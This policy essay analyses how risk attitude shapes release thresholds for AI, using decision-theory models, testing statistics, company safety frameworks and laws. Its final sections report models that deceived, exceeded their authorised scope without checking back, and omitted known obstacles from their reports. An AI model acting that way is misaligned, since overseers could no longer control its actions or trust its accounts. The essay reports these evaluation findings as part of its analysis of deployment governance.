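# Whose risk attitude should set pass-fail thresholds for AI deployment

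## Pass-fail thresholds for AI release and where a risk attitude enters them

A deployment gate is a rule that an AI system must pass a stated test or standard before its developer releases it. Software teams have long used such gates for ordinary code, and AI developers now use them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds beyond which they would treat a model's severe risks as intolerable unless adequately reduced (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024).

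A gate can have more than two outcomes. *AgentAssay* (2026), which describes a way of testing AI agents, defines a gate as a function that takes test verdicts and returns "deploy", "block" or, for inconclusive results, "manual". Manual review still needs a limit, but the reviewer has to decide how much risk to take without a written rule.

Checking an AI system against a release threshold is usually trivial. In an example from *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), an organisation has a risk threshold of 0.25 and its system has an estimated risk score of 0.18, so the system is acceptable for deployment. The hard part was choosing the threshold of 0.25 beforehand.

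### An invented case: the water works

Suppose a company has built an AI system to control chemical dosing at a city's water works. Testers run it through 500 simulated years, and it poisons the supply in five of them, so the estimated harm rate is 1% a year. The city will install the system for one year if the rate is below a limit, and will otherwise keep its current equipment.

Where the limit should lie depends on four things:

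- the probability of harm;
- the value placed on each outcome, meaning how good or bad it would be if it were certain to happen;
- the attitude to risk, or how far somebody will give up a better average outcome for a lower chance of a bad one;
- the standard of proof, or how sure the city must be that the true harm rate is below the limit.

Ana and Ben sit on the city's committee. Both accept the 1% estimate and agree that, compared with keeping the old equipment, a good year is worth 10 points and a poisoning is worth −500. Release has an average value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500, or 4.9 points, against zero for the old equipment. Ana decides by average value, so she votes for release. Her limit is a harm rate p of about 2%, where 10(1 − p) = 500p and the average gain falls to zero.

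Ben votes against. He grants that release is better on average, but he will not take a 1-in-100 chance of a poisoning for a gain of that size. He would accept a rate of 0.5%, at which the average gain is about 7.5 points, and nothing higher. A system with a harm rate of 1% passes Ana's gate and fails Ben's, though the two agree about the probabilities and about how bad a poisoning would be. They differ in risk attitude: Ben is risk-averse and Ana is neutral. (Ben's aversion could go into a decision formula as a number, the risk-aversion parameter.)

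An observer who knows only Ben's limit cannot tell whether it reflects his attitude to risk or a belief that a poisoning is worse than he admits. Someone who went by averages, as Ana does, would also choose a limit of 0.5% if a poisoning counted as a loss of 1,990 points instead of 500. To separate the two explanations, one has to ask Ben about outcomes that involve no chance. If he, like Ana, would give up fifty good years and no more to undo one certain poisoning, then his values match hers and the remaining difference is his attitude to risk. People may not be able to answer such questions reliably.

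Risk attitude also matters more when failures are correlated. If a thousand cities installed the system and its failures were independent, there would be about ten poisonings a year, and the total gain would be fairly predictable. Ben might still object to the poisonings, but he could hardly call the scheme a gamble. If all thousand copies shared a flaw that made them fail on the same day, the scheme would be a much larger gamble than installing the system in one city. Copies of one AI model do share their flaws, so assuming independent failures is hard to justify here.

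### How sure is sure enough

The 1% figure comes from only 500 simulated years. With five failures in 500, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. Cora, a third member of the committee, shares Ana's values and attitude to risk, and so has the same 2% limit. But she wants the top of the interval to lie below that limit. Because it doesn't, she votes with Ben, though for a different reason. If the testers ran 1,000 simulated years and saw ten failures, the top of the interval would fall to about 1.8% and Cora would change her vote. Ben would not, because the estimate would still be 1%. More testing can settle a dispute about proof, but not one about risk attitude.

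Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much testing a given standard requires when evaluators send a model adversarial prompts and count the harmful answers. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, they need 299 prompts without a harmful answer to keep the chance of wrongly certifying the model below 5%, and 459 to keep it below 1%. At Ben's harm-rate limit of 0.5%, they need 598 to keep that chance below 5%.

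When harms are rare, testing requires an unmanageable number of prompts. Kaur compares a model that does harm once in 1,000 prompts with one that does so half as often. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the benchmark AdvBench, is 0.77 times as probable for the worse model as for the better one, so it is very weak evidence that the model is the better one. Even a clean result on 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds that the model is the worse of the two if the worse model's harm rate is below roughly 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur's bound is less restrictive when skilled attackers do the testing. If an attack method nearly always succeeded against unsafe models and seldom against safe ones, one failed attempt could provide as much evidence as thousands of clean prompts.

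In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose certifying AI systems in two stages. An authority first sets the acceptable failure rate, and testers then establish whether the system meets it. Levy and Perl insist that engineering alone cannot supply the rate, and they compare it to a speed limit, where society accepts the accidents that remain at that speed because people also want to travel. This seems right, but the testing stage, which they treat as technical, also involves a value judgement. Testers need a confidence level, which is 99% in one of the paper's examples, and the choice of level reflects a view about how bad it would be to certify an unsafe system by mistake.

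Koessler and colleagues treat two of the four ingredients, the limit on risk and the standard of proof, as one. They describe a risk-averse body as one that worries more about approving a dangerous system than about holding back a harmless one, and so sets a stricter limit to leave a margin of safety. A strict limit and a strict standard of proof often have the same effect in practice. But the two call for different remedies, as Ben and Cora show, and a committee that cannot tell them apart may commission more tests when its members actually disagree about how much risk to take.

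### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The city's limit is a risk threshold, a limit on the probability and severity of harm that it will accept. Koessler and colleagues distinguish this from a capability threshold, a level of ability in an AI model at which extra safeguards are required. A risk threshold for cybercrime might limit how many percentage points a model can add to the yearly probability of a certain amount of damage. A capability threshold might be the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. Unlike the capability threshold, which describes only the model, the risk threshold also depends on who has access to the model, what they want to do with it and how well their targets defend themselves.

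Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle, because harm is what people care about, but they advise against relying on them yet because nobody can estimate the risks well. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the worst outcomes are improbable, which makes estimates of them poor in any industry. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about hostile groups and weak points in society. In addition, a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty makes that easy. Testing what a model can do is simpler, so they recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

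Two years later, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that capability thresholds were still the usual test of acceptable risk for frontier AI. They added that these thresholds mostly capture whether a harm is possible and often leave out how likely it is. They also considered the thresholds poorly suited to harms that capability tests don't reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights.

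It can look as though a capability threshold avoids the question of acceptable risk, since it refers only to what a model can do. It does not, and a formula from Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, helps to show why. For each kind of misuse they calculate

expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success.

Suppose a government will accept two additional successful attacks on hospitals a year, and criminals make 1,000 attempts a year. The capability threshold should then be a 0.2 percentage point increase in the criminals' chance of success, because that increase would produce two more successful attacks. If criminals made 10,000 attempts, the threshold should be 0.02 points. A company that left the threshold at 0.2 points while attempts rose tenfold would in effect have accepted twenty additional successful attacks a year,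 perhaps without noticing. Any capability threshold implies an accepted amount of harm, even if nobody has calculated it.

The form of release matters just as much. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model might be unacceptable with public access and acceptable if only vetted customers could use it. They modelled an AI system about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026. Its developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the added harm below a benchmark of one billion dollars a year. They chose the inputs themselves for illustration, so the percentage deserves little trust. Even so, a capability threshold that leaves out the conditions of release does not determine the level of risk.

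Anterola and colleagues also propose requiring extra safeguards once a model completes a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish, even once in a fixed set of trials. No model had done so before 2026, and they argue that a line between never and sometimes is harder to dispute than a chosen success rate. That is a practical advantage, but it does not make the line neutral. Success rates in these tests rise with the amount of computation the model may use, so whoever sets the computing budget partly decides which models cross the line. Whoever releases a model that falls just short of the line also accepts the remaining risk.

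Companies seldom state this judgement explicitly. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the published safety policies of twelve developers and found that none states its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. They argue that without such a statement, a company defines acceptable risk implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, which makes its definition hard for outsiders to scrutinise.

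### What "legitimately chosen" means

Setting a limit requires a risk attitude. Going by averages, as Ana does, is one such attitude, and there is no obvious default. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that appetites for risk vary greatly between sectors, kinds of institution and countries. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026), a mathematical treatment of checks before release, assumes that each stakeholder has their own measure for judging a proposed deployment and their own minimum that it must reach. But a single system either goes into the water works or does not, so some people will live under a limit they would not have picked. That raises the question of who may pick it and how.

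The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes legitimacy as a virtue of political institutions and of the decisions made within them, and distinguishes a descriptive and a normative use of the word. A decision is legitimate in the descriptive sense if people in fact accept it, and in the normative sense if it deserves their acceptance. The normative sense is the relevant one for thresholds. As a working definition, a threshold is legitimately chosen if the people bound by it have reason to accept it even if they would have chosen otherwise. The people bound by a threshold include those who have to live with the harm as well as those who have to obey the rule.

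Ben drinks the city's water. If the city adopts Ana's 2%, he will think the limit too loose. The definition is met if the way the city reached 2% gives him a reason to go along with it for now, even if he still disagrees and campaigns for a stricter limit. Suppose instead that an engineer at the company had privately settled on 0.5%. Ben would like the result, but Ana would have no reason to accept it. A lack of complaints is also weak evidence that residents accept a limit, since those who have never heard of the gate will not complain about it. Levy and Perl set a similar condition for their certificates. The authority must state the failure rate publicly and reach it through a process that is defensible to the people the system affects. They leave open what that process should be.

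Four parties have some claim to choose the risk attitude. The developer builds and tests the system and earns money from its release. The user decides whether to adopt it and benefits most directly. The exposed public is everyone a failure could harm, including people who never use the system and may not know it exists. The state, through a legislature or a regulator, can impose a limit on all the others. In the invented case, these are the company, the water works, the households it supplies and the water regulator. The groups overlap. Ben, for example, lives in one of the households, pays the water works for its service and votes for the government that appoints the regulator.

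## Working out the risk attitude that a threshold implies

### The loss ratio

Ana's limit of 2% reflects a loss of 500 points if the committee releases a system that poisons the supply and a loss of 10 points if it holds back one that would have run safely. The loss ratio, L, is the first loss divided by the second, so Ana's is 50.

The same reasoning works for any gate. Let p be the probability that a system is unsafe. Release costs less than delay on average, or no more, when

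p × cost of an unsafe release ≤ (1 − p) × cost of a needless delay.

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) and by the cost of an unsafe release gives

p / (1 − p) ≤ 1/L.

The left side is the odds that the system is unsafe, so the rule is to release when those odds are at most 1/L. As a probability, the limit is 1/(1 + L), which for Ana is 1/51, or about 2%. We can also use the rule to work out the loss ratio from a limit. Ben's limit of 0.5%, or odds of 1 to 199, corresponds to a loss ratio of 199.

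Kaur uses this rule to work out how many tests an evaluator needs. The evaluator starts with prior odds, meaning the odds before any testing that the system is unsafe. A test result multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result from an unsafe system divided by its probability from a safe one. To bring the odds down to 1/L, the tests must produce a likelihood ratio of at most

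1 / (L × prior odds).

Take a regulator who has a loss ratio of 100 and thinks at the outset that the system is as likely to be unsafe as safe. The prior odds are 1, so the likelihood ratio must be 1/100 or less. Kaur again assumes that a safe system does harm half as often as an unsafe one, whose harm rate is h. If n independent trials produce no harm, the regulator can release the system once

[(1 − h) / (1 − h/2)]^n ≤ 1/100.

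At a harm rate of 1 in 100, the bracket is about 0.995 and n is 915. At 1 in 1,000 the regulator needs 9,204 clean trials, and at 1 in 10,000 it needs 92,097. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, enough only for the 1 in 100 rate. These trial counts are minimums, because test prompts are seldom independent. If an evaluator writes them in families of 25 similar prompts, and answers within a family have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction raises the first count from 915 to about 3,100.

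The number of trials needed, n, depends much less on the loss ratio, L, than on how rare the harm is. Raising L from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the 915 trials, because n grows with the logarithm of L. Making the harm a hundred times rarer multiplies the trials by about a hundred.

Kaur describes this calculation as converting a risk tolerance into a number of tests. That wording is easy to misread, because L compares only the losses from the two errors and doesn't include an attitude to risk. A regulator with a loss ratio of 100 may be risk-neutral and think that an unsafe release would do a hundred times as much damage as a needless delay. Where lives are at stake, ordinary valuations produce far higher ratios. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million (Jones, 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*). If a needless delay costs each person $1,000 and an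 unsafe system would kill everyone exposed to it, L is 10,000 and even a risk-neutral regulator's limit is about 0.01%. A strict threshold alone is therefore not evidence of risk aversion. Koessler and colleagues' risk-averse body worries more about approving a dangerous system than about holding back a harmless one, but that description could fit any body with a loss ratio above 1.

### Risk aversion as curved utility

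Decision theorists have two standard ways of putting risk aversion into a formula, and one example can show both. Suppose society's resources equal 1. Releasing an AI system will cut them to 0.1 with probability p and otherwise raise them to 1.1. What is the highest p at which somebody would still release it?

Someone who decides by average resources will release as long as 1.1(1 − p) + 0.1p is at least 1, which holds when p is at most 10%. The possible loss is nine times the possible gain, so L is 9.

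Most people would probably want a lower limit. One reason is that resources matter more when there are few of them. Economists express this with a utility function, which assigns a number to how good each level of resources is. If the curve flattens as resources rise, a loss of 0.9 does more damage than nine gains of 0.1 would make up for. The most common form has constant relative risk aversion:

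u(c) = c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or ln c when γ = 1.

Here c is the level of resources and γ (gamma) is the risk-aversion parameter. One more unit of resources is worth c^(−γ), so doubling resources halves the value of the next unit when γ is 1 and cuts it to an eighth when γ is 3. At γ = 0 the curve is a straight line and the person is risk-neutral. "Constant relative" means people treat a gamble over a given percentage of their resources the same way whether they are rich or poor.

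At the highest acceptable p, release and the present situation have equal expected utility:

(1 − p) × u(1.1) + p × u(0.1) = u(1).

Solving for p gives

p = [u(1.1) − u(1)] / [u(1.1) − u(0.1)].

With γ = 1, u(1.1) is 0.0953, u(1) is 0 and u(0.1) is −2.3026, so the limit is 0.0953 / 2.3979, or 4.0%. With γ = 3, the function becomes −1/(2c²), which gives −0.4132, −0.5 and −50 for the same three inputs, so the limit is 0.0868 / 49.5868, or 0.175%. With γ = 5, it is about 0.003%, or 1 in 31,500.

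Nearly all of this change comes from the disaster. As γ rises from 1 to 5, the utility of the 10% gain falls only from 0.095 to 0.079, while the utility lost in a disaster grows from 2.3 to about 2,500. The limit also becomes very sensitive to the disaster's severity. At γ = 3, it would fall about a hundredfold, to 0.0017%, if the disaster left a hundredth of society's resources instead of a tenth. A high γ thus puts most of the weight on extreme poverty that no modern society has experienced. A γ measured from everyday choices, if anyone can measure one reliably, may not apply to such conditions.

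### Risk aversion as extra weight on worse outcomes

Ana and Ben agree on how good each outcome is, so curved utility cannot explain why Ben is more cautious than Ana.

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, sets out a theory with room for it, risk-weighted expected utility. The theory keeps values, probabilities and attitude to risk apart, and a weighting function r represents the attitude: how far a person will trade a worse bad case for a better good case. To evaluate a gamble, list its outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and calculate

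u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)],

where Pᵢ is the probability of getting outcome xᵢ or a better one. The calculation starts from the worst outcome, which the person is sure of at least, and adds each possible improvement. If r(q) = q, each improvement counts in proportion to its probability and the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(q) = q², an improvement with a 50% chance counts for only 25% of its value, so the gamble's value moves towards its worst outcome.

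Buchak gives the example of a worker who has a steady job with utility 4 and could join a risky start-up. The start-up's average utility is 4.01, so a risk-neutral worker would slightly prefer it. For a worker with the risk function r(q) = q², the start-up's value falls to 3.10, so that worker keeps the steady job.

In the release example, suppose utility is simply equal to resources and r(q) = q². The worst outcome is 0.1 and the improvement on it is 1.0, with probability 1 − p. Release is acceptable up to the point where

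0.1 + (1 − p)² × 1.0 = 1,

so (1 − p)² = 0.9, 1 − p = 0.949 and p = 5.1%. Ben is more cautious than this. His limit at the water works corresponds to r(q) = q⁴, since −500 + (1 − p)⁴ × 510 reaches zero at a p of about 0.5%.

The two kinds of risk aversion can also occur together, as in the last row below. The right-hand column gives the loss ratio at which a risk-neutral person would set the same limit.

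| Utility and weighting | Highest acceptable p | Equivalent loss ratio |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0, no extra weighting | 10% | 9 |
| γ = 1, no extra weighting | 4.0% | 24 |
| γ = 2, no extra weighting | 1.0% | 99 |
| γ = 3, no extra weighting | 0.175% | 570 |
| γ = 5, no extra weighting | 0.003% | 31,500 |
| γ = 0, r(q) = q² | 5.1% | 18 |
| γ = 1, r(q) = q² | 2.0% | 49 |

Squaring the probabilities roughly halves the limit, whatever γ is. Raising γ from 1 to 3 reduces it by a factor of more than 20.

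Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to weight outcomes in this way. Buchak argues that averaging is only one way to combine possible outcomes and that there is no special reason to think it is the right one, then asks what risks people may take on behalf of others. According to Briggs's (2015) review of Buchak's earlier book, *Risk and Rationality*, the main objection to this weighting is based on the sure-thing principle, under which a choice between two options should not depend on cases where both lead to the same result.

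The release example shows how the theory breaks this principle. Suppose a committee has r(q) = q² and is considering a system whose p is 6%. It refuses to release the system, because its limit for p is 5.1%. Then suppose there is an even chance that some other technology will soon deliver the same 10% gain safely, in which case nobody will switch the AI system on. The committee has to decide before it knows whether that will happen. Refusing is now worth 1 + 0.5² × 0.1, or 1.025, and releasing is worth 0.1 + 0.97² × 1.0, or 1.041, so the committee approves the system. Yet its decision makes a difference only if the other technology fails, and in that case it would rather have refused. Buchak replies that how much an outcome adds to a gamble's value can reasonably depend on what else might happen. That may adequately defend a private person's choices, but a public regulator would find it harder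 to explain why a system's approval depended on an unrelated invention.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) applies curved utility to AI. In the simplest version of the model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption per person by 10% and carries a 1% risk of human extinction. Society chooses how many years to use the AI.

To compare the two, Jones needs a value for a year of life. Economists' estimates of the value of reducing deaths imply that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000. Average consumption is around $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. A 1% risk of extinction is then equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so society should start using the AI. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more years' consumption, and society should stop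 when a year of life is worth ten.

How soon that happens depends on γ. If consumption, c, is 1 today, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c when γ is 1. It reaches ten only after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached 33%. When γ is 2, the value is 7c − 1, which reaches ten after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen 57% and the total risk has reached 4%. When γ is 3, society should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

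The annual risk matters at least as much. If it is 2% instead of 1%, the first year costs 12% of consumption and gains 10%, so society should never start, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. Jones made up both figures for illustration.

A second version of the model doesn't need an annual figure, because society faces a single risk of extinction when it adopts the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average.

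| What AI brings if it goes well | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

In the second row, even infinite consumption hardly raises the limit when γ is 2 or 3, because utility has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1 and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. Longer lives raise the limit much more. Their benefit is measured in years of life, as is the loss from extinction, so it does not shrink as the utility curve flattens. Once AI doubles life expectancy, moving γ from 2 to 3 makes little difference.

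The answer to Jones's question therefore depends on γ as long as the benefits of AI are mainly material. In this model γ describes how quickly additional consumption loses its value, so γ = 2 does not mean a moderately cautious society, nor γ = 3 a very cautious one. The model is risk-neutral about lives, so a 10% chance that everybody dies counts as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people see these two cases differently and that their view could justify lower limits. The model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer.

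The meaning of γ depends on what it applies to, so a policymaker who took γ = 2 from a study of consumption and applied it to lifespans, or the reverse, would be using a meaningless number. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses the same kind of utility function for years of healthy life instead of consumption, with γ = 0.26, a typical value in health economics. In Bostrom's simplest case, people have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so if they considered only average lifespan, they should accept a risk of death of up to 97%. A γ of 0.26 would lower that to about 93%. The assumed lifespan affects this result far more than the risk attitude does, and Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today.

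### One threshold, many possible attitudes

All these calculations derive a threshold from a risk attitude. Outsiders usually have to infer the attitude from the threshold, and as with Ben's limit, the threshold alone doesn't give them enough information to do so. Economists call this an identification problem.

Even if a regulator is risk-neutral, its threshold alone does not reveal its loss ratio, because the amount of testing in Kaur's formula depends on the loss ratio multiplied by the prior odds that the system is unsafe. A regulator that demands 915 clean trials at a harm rate of 1 in 100 may have a loss ratio of 100 and think the system equally likely to be safe or unsafe. It could instead have a loss ratio of 1,000 and think the system ten times as likely to be safe as unsafe, or a loss ratio of 25 and think it four times as likely to be unsafe as safe.

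Different risk attitudes could also explain the same threshold. Suppose a public body announces a limit of 4.0% for the release example. It could have γ = 1, or it could value resources in proportion to their amount but weight improvements by r(q) = q^2.6. It could be risk-neutral and count each unit of lost resources 2.7 times, perhaps because disasters also kill people. Or it could be risk-neutral but dislike unknown probabilities. It might then suspect that the true risk is up to two and a half times the official estimate and act on the higher figure, much as Cora did when she required the top of the confidence interval to be below her limit.

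A second decision with different stakes helps narrow this down. Suppose a disaster would leave society with half its resources instead of a tenth.

| Explanation of the 4.0% limit | Limit if a disaster leaves a tenth | Limit if a disaster leaves half |
|---|---|---|
| Curved utility, γ = 1 | 4.0% | 12.1% |
| Extra weight on the worse outcome, r(q) = q^2.6 | 4.0% | 6.8% |
| Losses count 2.7 times | 4.0% | 6.9% |
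| Estimated risk multiplied by 2.5 | 4.0% | 6.7% |

The second limit distinguishes curved utility from the other three explanations, because curved utility makes the body much more relaxed about the smaller disaster. The other three remain almost impossible to tell apart.

*Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2018) describes the same difficulty in research on insurance. What a household will pay for one policy is compatible with a range of combinations, from strongly curved utility with little extra weight on the loss to slightly curved utility with a lot of extra weight. The paper proves that only one of these combinations also fits what the household will pay for a second policy with a different deductible. A household that only gives the loss extra weight will pay exactly twice as much for full cover as for cover of half the loss. One with curved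 utility will pay less than twice as much, because once half the loss is covered, the remaining half hurts less. The paper also notes that the extra weight may simply be a belief that the loss is more likely than the statistics suggest, and the second policy cannot show whether it is.

The distinction affects predictions. In Barseghyan and colleagues' hypothetical insurance market, two models fit the demand for full cover equally well but predict different demand for policies with a deductible. Similarly, an official who wrongly attributed the 4.0% limit to γ = 1 would expect the public body to accept a 12% risk of the smaller disaster, when it might refuse anything above 7%.

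Different questions are needed to tell the remaining explanations apart. If the body would accept a 10% risk once a long operating record had established the probability, then its caution came from distrust of the estimate. Asking about outcomes that involve no chance, as with Ben, would show whether it places an unusually high value on the loss. If the answers ruled out both, extra weighting would remain as the explanation. In principle, a person's preferences are enough to work out their utilities, probabilities and weighting function separately, as a theorem in Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* (2014) shows. But the theorem needs a very large set of consistent preferences, and a deployment gate supplies only one preference.

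Attitudes to time also make a threshold harder to interpret, because a strict limit on an extinction risk may come from patience as well as caution. When Jones gives the future more weight, the highest acceptable risk in exchange for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner who cares about the distant future would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid even a nearly negligible long-run risk of extinction.

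Institutions could make outsiders' work easier by publishing what went into their thresholds. Kaur proposes a reporting template in which evaluators state the loss ratio and the prior odds behind their standard of evidence, which would separate their beliefs about the system from everything else. The template has no entry for γ or for a weighting function, so a reader who sees a loss ratio of 570 cannot tell whether the evaluator thought a disaster was 570 times as bad as a delay or started from a ratio of 9 and a γ of 3.

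## Thresholds set by the developer, which is the usual practice now

In the invented case, a company supplies the system and a city committee decides how much risk to take. With frontier AI, the company that builds and tests the model usually also decides what level of risk is acceptable and judges whether its own model meets that level.

### Who decides inside the companies

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, staff specialists write a Risk Report every three to six months on the catastrophic risks from the company's models. The report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, who make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any release that depends on it. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold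 the company to its mission. According to Anthropic's announcement of a new trustee (2026), the trustees are independent of management and investors and hold no equity.

The two officials can decide alone except when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on an argument about marginal risk, the risk a system adds to a chosen baseline such as the models already available. The argument is that AI systems like Anthropic's pose a high risk across the industry, but that Anthropic's own models add little to it. In such cases, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report, and the company must describe how its models compare with competitors', the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

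Anthropic's policy sets no maximum probability of catastrophe and no scale for the benefits, but the Risk Report has to explain whether the company believes that the benefits justify the risks, and why. Two of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) are that expected harm from known misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) is low, and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. One person might call a 1% chance very unlikely while another might keep the phrase for 1 in 10,000, so both could sign such a report and still disagree about whether to release the model.

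Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Because of competition, version 3.0 (February 2026) no longer committed Anthropic to this restriction regardless of what its rivals did.

OpenAI has a similar chain of command. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The framework has two capability thresholds. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the "Critical" level could open new routes. Neither level bars release. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model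 to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, and the company released it with stronger safeguards. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and its leadership decides what counts as sufficient and therefore how much risk to accept.

*OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026. OpenAI still applied the High and Critical levels to a new model that November. There is also a dispute about who does the assessing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

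The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a corporate governance body judges it before general release. Google does not put a number on "acceptable", which matches what Stelling and colleagues found across the industry.

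### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model had fallen short of the company's safety bar, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two evaluations, one of whether the model stays within the scope its user has authorised and the other of whether it accurately reports what it has done.

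OpenAI ran these tests and judged the results itself. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, a London press office, as *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford noted that OpenAI had not publicly stated what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, added that the information released so far did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Without a published pass mark or estimate of harm, outsiders cannot calculate even a loss ratio for this decision, let alone a risk attitude.

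One guess is that OpenAI's bar was "no worse than the last model". For GPT-6 Astra, the company had built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra the same test, a single failure would have made it worse than its predecessor. That would be a strict bar, but only because the previous model happened to do so well.

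OpenAI's next release makes the guess less likely. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, seven weeks later. In its safety document for the release, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. Accurate reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short, so OpenAI seems to have accepted some decline there this time. Perhaps the decline was smaller, the safeguards were better, or the company valued the new model's benefits more highly. Each explanation implies a different attitude to risk, and the public evidence does not favour any of them.

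The scientists who commented welcomed the decision. Baronchelli found it peculiar that anyone would debate it, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison supports withholding the model, but carmakers also have to meet braking standards set by public authorities, while OpenAI was applying its own standards, which gave no assurance about its next decision. Barez did not want such choices to depend solely on a company's voluntary process and called for independent oversight. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable boundaries.

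### What the law leaves to the developer

Legislators have made developers disclose more about their thresholds, but have mostly left the acceptable level to them.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) deals with the question most directly. Developers who sign it commit to defining and justifying their own criteria for acceptable systemic risk, and to going ahead only if their model meets them. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can still demand further safeguards and, if necessary, restrict a model or take it off the market. It can do so without having announced what level of risk it would accept.

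California's SB 53 (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess their thresholds. The law covers catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The legislature defined how severe the harm must be but let companies decide what probability of it is acceptable. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for writing a lax one and following it.

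New York nearly took the final choice away from developers. The RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's, so developers there also choose the acceptable level of risk.

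The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six of them had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor can check whether a company keeps to its risk limit, but the company will still choose that limit unless the minimum standards for internal controls, due in January 2027, include an acceptable level of risk.

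### The case for leaving the choice to the developer

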